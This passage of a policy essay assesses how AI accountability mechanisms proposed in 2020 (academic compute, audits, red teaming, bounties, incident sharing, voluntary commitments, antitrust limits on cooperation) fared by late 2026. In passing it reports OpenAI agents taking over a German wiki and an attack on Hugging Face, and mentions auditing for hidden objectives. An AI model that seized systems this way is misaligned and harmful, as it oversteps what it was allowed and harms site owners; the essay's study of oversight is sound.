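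The computing power is modest when divided among that many users. If all 900 had shared the equivalent of 5,000 H100s at once, each would have had five or six. The hardware sits in many places, so no team could use the whole pilot as a single machine. Even if one could have, it would have needed about seven months at 40% utilisation to repeat the Llama training run.

In September 2026, NSF awarded the San Diego centre $35 million over five years to run NAIRR's new operations centre. According to GrantExec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*, the money covers operations, management and coordination, but not research or new hardware. New chips will therefore have to come from other budgets or from the partner companies. No law specifically establishes NAIRR either, though a bipartisan group of senators reintroduced a bill in 2026 to do so, according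 to MeriTalk's *NSF Launches Operations Center for National AI Research Resource*.

NSF also pays for access to commercial clouds through a programme called CloudBank. Biz New Orleans' *National Science Foundation Expands Access to the Cloud* reports that CloudBank has a budget of $20 million and is expected to support about 500 projects a year for five years. That is about $8,000 per project per year. If an H100 costs $2 an hour to rent, each project could rent one for 4,000 hours a year, whereas Meta used 30.84 million GPU hours for its largest Llama 3.1 model.

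Allen and Taufer worry about who gets computing time. Between 2014 and 2023, researchers at the most research-intensive US universities used about three-quarters of the computing time on shared national resources. This is a serious problem for a scientist at a small college, but it matters less for the 2020 report's purpose, because a few well-equipped teams could test a company's claim on everyone's behalf if they chose to.

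### California's unfunded cluster

SB 53, the California law that requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents, also provides for CalCompute, a public cloud computing cluster, preferably belonging to the University of California. The law's text, available on CounselStack, calls for a consortium of 14 people, including four from universities and national laboratories and three from trade unions. The consortium is to report by 1 January 2027 on what the cluster would cost, who should run it and how to choose its users.

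None of this takes effect until the legislature funds it. According to California Compute, the legislature had not done so by May 2026, and officials were waiting for the money before appointing anyone. In August, the Legislative Analyst's Office's *General Fund Discretionary Spending in the 2026‑27 Spending Plan* (2026) had no line for CalCompute. The money could have come from another fund, which that list would not cover, but a state register, the Government Operations Agency's *Report Section 11546.8 of the Government Code*, still showed no report that month.

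A volunteer group that also calls itself CalCompute decided to write its own version of the report, and in July it asked donors for about $13,700. It planned to spend $10,000 of this, roughly half the price of one A100, on computing, partly to reproduce published findings and to test open models' resistance to misuse. These uses are close to what Brundage and colleagues had in mind.

### How much of the computing goes to checking companies?

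The programmes' published totals do not show whether academic researchers have the computing power to test industry's claims. In their announcements, NSF and the San Diego centre count projects, teams and partners but do not break these down by purpose. A breakdown by scientific field would not help much, because a "computer science" project might test a company's model or use it to write software.

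NAIRR's stated goals include advancing "AI interpretability, security and trust", according to Bruch, along with faster discovery, a trained workforce and wider use of public and private resources. But the operations centre's deputy director stressed its fit with the White House's Genesis Mission, which focuses on using AI for scientific discovery. Utah's officials hope Redtail will speed up research on cancer, Alzheimer's disease, mental health and genetics, according to Utah News Dispatch's *University of Utah's 'AI supercomputer' debuts among fastest systems in the world* (2026). These are good goals, but a programme could achieve all of them without testing any AI company's claims.

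The programmes could settle the question with little effort by asking each applicant whether the project tests a developer's claim, then publishing how many processor-hours went to projects that do.

Some tests would still depend on the companies being tested. OpenAI and Microsoft are partners in NAIRR, and a researcher who relies on their computing credits may hesitate to embarrass them. Public money avoids this problem only if it pays for the computing.

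### A dispute between two companies

Academics have settled at least one important disagreement about industry's results. In 2020, OpenAI researchers published a rule for how large a model to train with a given amount of compute, and in 2022 DeepMind researchers published a different one. Under OpenAI's rule, the best number of parameters grew roughly in proportion to C^0.73, where C is the training compute. Under DeepMind's, it grew roughly as C^0.5. With 100 times as much compute, a developer would make its model about 29 times larger under OpenAI's rule and 10 times larger under DeepMind's. Under either rule, it would use the rest of the compute to train on more text.

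In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024), Porian and colleagues, a mostly academic team, investigated why OpenAI's result differed from DeepMind's rule. They trained many small models, reproduced OpenAI's result, and identified three causes of the difference. OpenAI had left out the computing done in a model's last layer, used a warm-up period that was too long for small models, and not adjusted the training settings to each model's size. After the team corrected these problems, its results agreed closely with DeepMind's rule. The team also found that DeepMind had been wrong about one reason for the difference.

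This is a good example of what Brundage and colleagues wanted, but the conditions were unusually favourable. Both companies had described their methods in detail, and the claim was about a pattern that appears in models small enough for academics to train. Nobody could check a claim about how safely GPT-6 Astra behaves by training models with fewer than a billion parameters.

### When the model is secret

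The 2020 report assumed that companies would keep publishing most of their research, so the obstacle to reproducing a commercial model would often be a lack of computing power. OpenAI abandoned that practice with GPT-4, and Marketplace reported in 2025 that all commercial frontier models were closed to some extent. A university with 200,000 GPUs could train a powerful model of its own, but it could not reproduce a company's model without the company's data and methods. If the university's model gave dangerous answers, the company could reply that its own model was different.

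For these models, access now limits researchers more than hardware does. Developers run programmes that give researchers free or cheaper use of their models. OpenAI, for example, has offered approved researchers up to $1,000 in credits, and Anthropic has a similar programme for work on safety. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, $1,000 pays for 100,000 exchanges of 1,000 tokens each, which would usually be enough to find a flaw that appears once in 10,000 attempts. But AI agents may use a million tokens on a single task, so the same money would pay for only 100 tasks.

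The larger weakness is that these researchers, whom the developer chooses, mostly get the same black-box access as customers. Buying access in bulk doesn't change this. The University of California agreed in November 2026 to pay OpenAI $1.2 million a year for ChatGPT and coding tools across its ten campuses, according to the Los Angeles Times' *UC jumps into AI with systemwide OpenAI deal as faculty urge caution* (2026). The fee covers basic models, and campuses must pay extra for more advanced ones. Professors can use these tools to look for errors and bias, but not to find their causes.

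Open-weight models, which anyone can download, let researchers do much more. They can examine the model's internals, retrain it and repeat an experiment years later on exactly the same model. Chris Lupo of Cal Poly San Luis Obispo, which has just built its own AI data centre, says in CalMatters' *Why California's universities are setting up their own AI data centers* (2026) that academics who run their own models need not worry that a company will change one in the middle of an experiment. Much of the outside research on red teaming and hidden objectives has used open models for similar reasons.

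Computing power is again the limit here. A model with a trillion parameters takes up two terabytes at two bytes per parameter, so a researcher would need at least 25 A100s just to load it. Automated testing multiplies the computing required. The AuditBench study, for example, needed 896 investigations for each set of tools. The public programmes could help substantially with this research, because they can lend a team dozens of GPUs for a few weeks.

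However, findings from an open model may not apply to a closed one. A University of California spokesperson told CalMatters that OpenAI's models were more advanced than open-weight ones. A weakness in a downloaded model is only a reason to look for the same weakness in a commercial product. It can disprove a general claim, such as that a certain kind of safeguard always works, but it cannot show whether OpenAI's version of that safeguard works.

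Most open-weight developers also keep their training data secret, which makes it hard to learn why a model behaves as it does. Researchers who need to control the data have to train a model themselves. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, did this to study how to stop a model from giving instructions for making biological weapons. Its executive director, Stella Biderman, told Marketplace that companies may avoid publishing research that could expose them to regulation or lawsuits, as tobacco companies did with research on lung cancer. She wants research that doesn't depend on large technology companies. EleutherAI relies on grants and donated cloud services.

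## Why were some mechanisms adopted and others not?

Computing power for academic researchers is unusual among the ten mechanisms because governments had to fund it. Most of the others depended on developers, which adopted some and neglected others. Large developers made red teaming routine within a few years of the 2020 report. But the most detailed accounts of how much computing power a project used came from BigScience and the Allen Institute for AI rather than the leading companies, even though writing one would cost very little compared with the project.

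The table sets out three things that might explain the difference.

| Mechanism | Uptake by late 2026 | Who controls the findings? | Does it improve the product? | Have governments pushed for it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third-party auditing | Many model tests, few real audits | Partly the auditor | Yes, if it finds flaws | Increasingly |
| Red teaming | Routine at large developers | The developer | Yes | Since 2023 |
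| Bounties | Standing programmes for safety, few for bias | Usually the developer | Yes | Since 2023 |
| Incident sharing | Irregular but growing | The developer, unless outsiders find out | Mostly other companies' products | Yes, with laws in force |
| Audit trails | Standards nearly finished | The developer | Somewhat | Yes, but the EU postponed its rules |
| Interpretability | Active research, some use in audits | The developer | Somewhat | Little |
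| Privacy-preserving machine learning | Free tools, few large models | The developer | It protects data but can lower quality | Some, through privacy law |
| Secure hardware | Available on leading AI chips | Users can check some claims themselves | Yes, for customers with private data | Little |
| Compute measurement | Legal thresholds, few detailed public accounts | The developer | No | Since 2023 |
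| Academic computing | Large programmes, small shares per researcher | Academics | No | Governments pay for it |

### Cost and control

Developers have a reason to prefer mechanisms that are cheap and let them decide what to publish. Red teaming suits them because a company can choose the testers, fix the problems they find and write a few paragraphs about it in a system card. Bounties with non-disclosure agreements suit them too. An auditor, however, might publish a conclusion the company dislikes.

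Control probably matters more than money in whether a mechanism is adopted. At $2 per processor-hour, the computing for Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model would have cost about $62 million. The most limited audit that Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues described would cost $300,000 to $600,000, at most 1% of the computing cost.

Compute measurement does not fit this explanation neatly. Developers can easily measure their own compute, yet OpenAI would not publish even a total for GPT-4. Competitors might learn a lot from that figure. Apple is an exception in the other direction, because it let outsiders inspect the software behind Private Cloud Compute. It was selling privacy, and customers had little reason to believe its claims without evidence.

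### Value to the product

Apple's behaviour makes more sense if developers adopt mechanisms that make a product better or easier to sell. Red teams and jailbreak bounties find flaws before attackers do, and Nvidia can sell confidential computing to customers with sensitive data. Developers would have less reason to adopt differential privacy, which can make a model much less capable, or to give a detailed account of the compute they use, which does nothing for customers.

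Auditing is harder to explain this way, because outside testers have found problems that developers fixed before release, which gives developers a reason to want more of it. But a company can get much of this benefit from a few weeks of private testing. Letting the tester check the company's own claims and publish the results mainly helps other people. Developers have often adopted the part of a mechanism that finds flaws without the part that would give outsiders reason to trust them.

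Interpretability doesn't fit this explanation well either. Anthropic has invested in it for years, although the tools often fail to help auditors and have uncertain commercial value. Scientific curiosity and worry about future models are more likely motives.

### Laws and incidents

Government pressure best explains why developers adopted the mechanisms they otherwise had least reason to adopt. Legal thresholds gave them a reason to count training compute, and the European Union and California now require them to report certain incidents. But under these laws the information goes mostly to officials, so the public learns little. A law may also achieve little without money or enforcement, as California's unfunded computing cluster and New York's hiring audits show.

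Red teaming was spreading before any government asked for it. OpenAI used outside testers for DALL-E 2 in 2022, and Anthropic published the results of its red-teaming exercise with crowdworkers the same year. Secure AI chips also came to market without a law requiring them.

Incidents can change a company's behaviour faster than legislation. OpenAI published its disclosure framework 11 days after it acknowledged that its agents had taken over a German wiki. When Dario Amodei called for evaluators inside AI companies, he cited the attack on Hugging Face as a sign that the industry's safeguards were insufficient, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*.

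This explanation doesn't obviously apply to secure chips or interpretability, which developed without a comparable scandal. An incident also puts pressure on a company only if outsiders hear about it, so developers that nobody is watching closely will feel less pressure, however many incidents they have.

### From bias to catastrophe

Between 2021 and 2026, the focus of bounties shifted from bias at Twitter to weapons-related jailbreaks at Anthropic and OpenAI. *Frontier AI Auditing* does not include fairness among the risks to audit. One of AI companies' 2023 commitments to the White House has "harmful bias and discrimination" in its title, but its specific promises concern safety teams, safety research, privacy and children.

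Work on bias and privacy continued, which weakens the case that a shift in focus towards catastrophic risk determined which mechanisms were adopted. New York City began enforcing its bias audit requirement in 2023, and the EU's logging rules will cover AI used in hiring and credit decisions. Apple and Google have built private computing services.

Bias bounties may also have faded because bias is harder to score and fix than a jailbreak. There are too few cases to distinguish this explanation from a change in what developers worry about.

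### The White House commitments

The 2023 commitments are the best test so far of whether public promises make developers' conduct easier to check. Seven companies signed in July, eight more in September, and Apple a year later. The eight commitments covered:

- red teaming by insiders and outsiders
- sharing information about risks with governments and other companies
- protecting model weights from theft
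- bounties or similar schemes for outsiders who report flaws
- marking AI-generated audio and images
- publishing models' capabilities, limits and safety tests
- research on risks to society
- using AI to address problems such as climate change and cancer.

The commitments on red teaming, information sharing and bounties closely resemble recommendations from 2020. The companies said they intended to keep all eight commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force, but nobody set up a way to monitor whether they did.

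Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies on each one. Two researchers independently looked for evidence in what each company had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 75.6% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

The average was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%.

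| Promise | Average score |
|---|---|
| Report what models can do | 100% |
| Share information with other companies | 56.3% |
| Pay or reward outsiders who report flaws | 34.4% |
| Protect model weights | 17% |
| Share non-public information with government | 12.5% |
| Red-team all the listed types of risk | 12.5% |

The figure for protecting weights comes from the paper's abstract. The results section gives 22.9%, but that is inconsistent with the paper's report that 11 companies scored zero and none scored above two-thirds.

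Every company reported its models' capabilities, which also helps to advertise the models. Half of them scored zero for rewarding outsiders who report flaws, although bounties work better when more people know about them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic met the indicator for red teaming across all the listed risks, so even red teaming, the most widely adopted mechanism, was often narrower than promised.

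Wang and colleagues measured what outsiders could confirm, so a company that protected its weights well but published nothing about it would score zero. The scores are a good guide to how many of the companies' promises people could check, but not to how secure the companies were. The study also can't establish what the companies would have done without the commitments. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74.4%, against 40.7% for the others, but they include some of the largest developers and might have published more anyway.

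The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a broader measure, scores developers out of 100 on what they disclose about how they build their models, what the models can do and how people use them. The average rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40.69 in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Part of the fall may be due to that year's new indicators, and the group of companies had also changed. Still, IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, so a commercial developer can disclose far more than most do.

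The index's researchers asked 23 companies to take part in 2025. Only seven prepared their own reports, and the researchers wrote reports for six others. A public ranking may embarrass a company into publishing more, but the pressure is weak if the company can ignore the request and still sell its models.

### A pledge withdrawn

Anthropic once promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped that pledge in February 2026, when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it manages the risks of more capable models. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

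Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stopped while others carried on, less careful developers would set the pace and the world might be less safe. This is the collective action problem that Askell and colleagues described in 2019. The argument is reasonable, but any developer in a close race could use it to avoid stopping.

The old pledge was never easy to check, because Anthropic largely judged for itself whether its safeguards were adequate. But if it had admitted they were inadequate and continued anyway, anyone could have accused it of breaking its word. Under the new policy, people would also have to agree on what counts as a significant lead before they could establish that. Anthropic did add regular risk reports and a published safety roadmap, so outsiders may learn more about its models, even though the promise they can hold it to is weaker.

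OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning that summer after the attack on Hugging Face, despite the commercial cost. This suggests that an incident can lead a developer to stop training when a promise might not. By September, Amodei was asking developers to slow down together. A joint slowdown would address the objection to pausing alone, but it might be illegal.

### Could competitors legally cooperate?

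Antitrust law, which most countries outside the United States call competition law, restricts agreements between competitors. American courts treat some of these agreements as automatically illegal, such as those to fix prices or divide up customers. They judge many others by the "rule of reason", weighing how the agreement affects competition in its market.

Suppose three translation companies serve most customers. They could warn each other about a trick that makes their systems reveal private documents, which would benefit customers because each company could fix its own product. But if they agree to delay their next models by a year, customers lose a year of improvements. Even if the companies sincerely believe the delay is safer, that may not help them in court.

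The leading case is *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society banned its members from competing on price and argued that cheap engineering could be dangerous. The Supreme Court rejected this defence because Congress had already chosen competition as its policy, and the rule of reason did not allow defendants to argue that competition itself was unreasonable. Brundage and colleagues discussed the case in an appendix and noted that courts had consistently rejected safety as a defence of anticompetitive conduct, but they also said that properly governed cooperation could be lawful and benefit consumers.

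In *AI & Antitrust*, Hua and Belfield (2021) examined how European competition law applies to competitors monitoring each other's safety work, including through shared red teaming, incident sharing and compute accounting. Fines can reach 10% of a company's worldwide turnover. The legal risk is greatest when the shared information is recent, confidential and about one identifiable company, which is also when it is most useful for checking that company's claims. Compute figures are especially sensitive because computing is a large part of a developer's costs.

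European law allows some restrictive agreements that meet four conditions. The agreement must bring a real benefit, such as greater safety, and consumers must get a fair share of it. It must not restrict competition more than necessary or eliminate it in a substantial part of the market. Hua and Belfield thought that an agreement for competitors to monitor each other would probably fail the necessity condition, because an independent body could do the monitoring instead. That body could publish whether each company had complied, but it could not simply pass one company's secrets to another.

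The law therefore gives developers a reason to use the neutral auditors and incident-sharing bodies that the 2020 report proposed. The law does not justify failing to appoint an auditor or offer a bounty, since a company can do either alone.

The legal position in the United States became less clear in December 2024, when the Biden administration withdrew its guidelines on cooperation between competitors. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission began an inquiry into new guidelines in February 2026 but had issued none by that summer, according to aicentral's *The “Safety” Cartel*. In April 2026, the acting head of the department's antitrust division said it was monitoring collaboration between AI companies (Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026)).

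Amodei made the dispute public in September when he asked the government for a "narrow waiver" that would let companies hold certain conversations about safety. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reported that Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, thought everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that asked for regulation and an exemption together, because both could protect them from new competitors. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said his company was already discussing safety with Anthropic and Google and saw no need for a waiver. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the industry's request a ruse.

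On 18 September, subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, claiming the companies had illegally agreed to slow down. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* reports that the plaintiffs relied largely on rival executives' public support for Amodei's essay. They would have to prove an actual agreement, and praise for an essay may not be enough. Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) notes that the plaintiffs accept that AI may be dangerous, so their argument closely follows the engineers' case.

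Officials were less concerned about companies sharing technical warnings. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that the Justice Department was considering new guidance, possibly modeled on a 2014 statement that companies could usually share technical information about cybersecurity threats without breaking antitrust law. Similar guidance would help two developers exchange details of a jailbreak, but not agree on when to release their models. Guidance also does not prevent private lawsuits.

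The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) put the question to a panel of unnamed experts in November, and their most common view was that companies needed guidance but no exemption. One expert thought the engineers' case might prevent officials from weighing safety against lost competition at all.

Antitrust law is thus a serious obstacle to a joint slowdown, but it does less to explain the lack of incident sharing. The Frontier Model Forum's members signed their agreement to exchange information in March 2025, when the old guidelines had been withdrawn and not replaced.

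### What did the report itself cause?

The report's clearest links to later organizations are through its authors. Elizabeth Barnes was at OpenAI in 2020 and later founded the team that became METR. Miles Brundage co-founded AVERI, and Jack Clark, another OpenAI author, co-founded Anthropic. Jade Leung became chief technology officer of the UK AI Security Institute, and Logan Graham went on to lead a red team at Anthropic.

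These careers may show only that people who already cared about checking AI developers helped write the report. Clark and Gillian Hadfield had proposed regulatory markets the year before, and Barnes might have founded an evaluation group without the report. AVERI most plausibly grew out of the report, because Brundage took up the report's first recommendation almost directly.

The report also influenced later research. Hua and Belfield used its definition of AI and analysed several kinds of cooperation it had discussed. Belfield was one of the report's lead authors, so this is not independent evidence of its influence.

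The report's effect on policy is harder to establish. The White House commitments resemble its 2020 recommendations, but red teaming and bounties were already common in computer security, so the commitments could easily have included both without the report.

Several other developments would probably have happened without the report. Cloud customers wanted to protect their data, which gave chip makers a reason to extend secure enclaves to AI processors. The AI Incident Database was already under way. European product-safety law had long required technical records, and AI developers would have tested their own products for weaknesses once criminals began attacking them. The report gave these separate efforts a common purpose and may have helped people working on one see how the others were useful, but such influence is hard to trace.

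### Do the mechanisms take the place of regulation?

Critics such as Thomas Metzinger suspected that companies talked about ethics to delay legislation. The same suspicion applies, perhaps more strongly, to voluntary checks, because an outside test looks more like accountability than a list of principles does. A company can invite a friendly evaluator, publish a reassuring summary and tell legislators that the problem is under control. If the promise becomes too burdensome, the company can withdraw it, as Anthropic did with its pledge to pause.

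American policy since 2023 partly supports the critics. The White House commitments were meant to last until regulation replaced them. President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order on AI, but nobody cancelled the voluntary commitments. In September 2026, the White House and leading developers turned to another voluntary arrangement, this time with outside auditors. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* welcomed it partly because it might ease the concerns behind calls for more regulation, which is the effect the critics fear.

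The Cato Institute, which generally favours limited government, also pointed out that a voluntary public promise might give the FTC grounds to punish a company that broke it. That risk would give company lawyers a reason to keep the promise vague.

Brundage and colleagues said that regulation would be needed alongside their mechanisms. They hoped that learning what people could check, and at what cost, would help legislators write better rules.

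This answers the charge that the report was meant to prevent regulation, but not the charge that companies might use its ideas to do so. The EU, California, New York and Illinois all passed laws on matters the report had covered, so voluntary checks did not stop legislation there. At the US federal level, voluntary promises have outlasted the one binding order, although industry lobbying and fear of losing to China might have produced the same result without any red teams or bounties.
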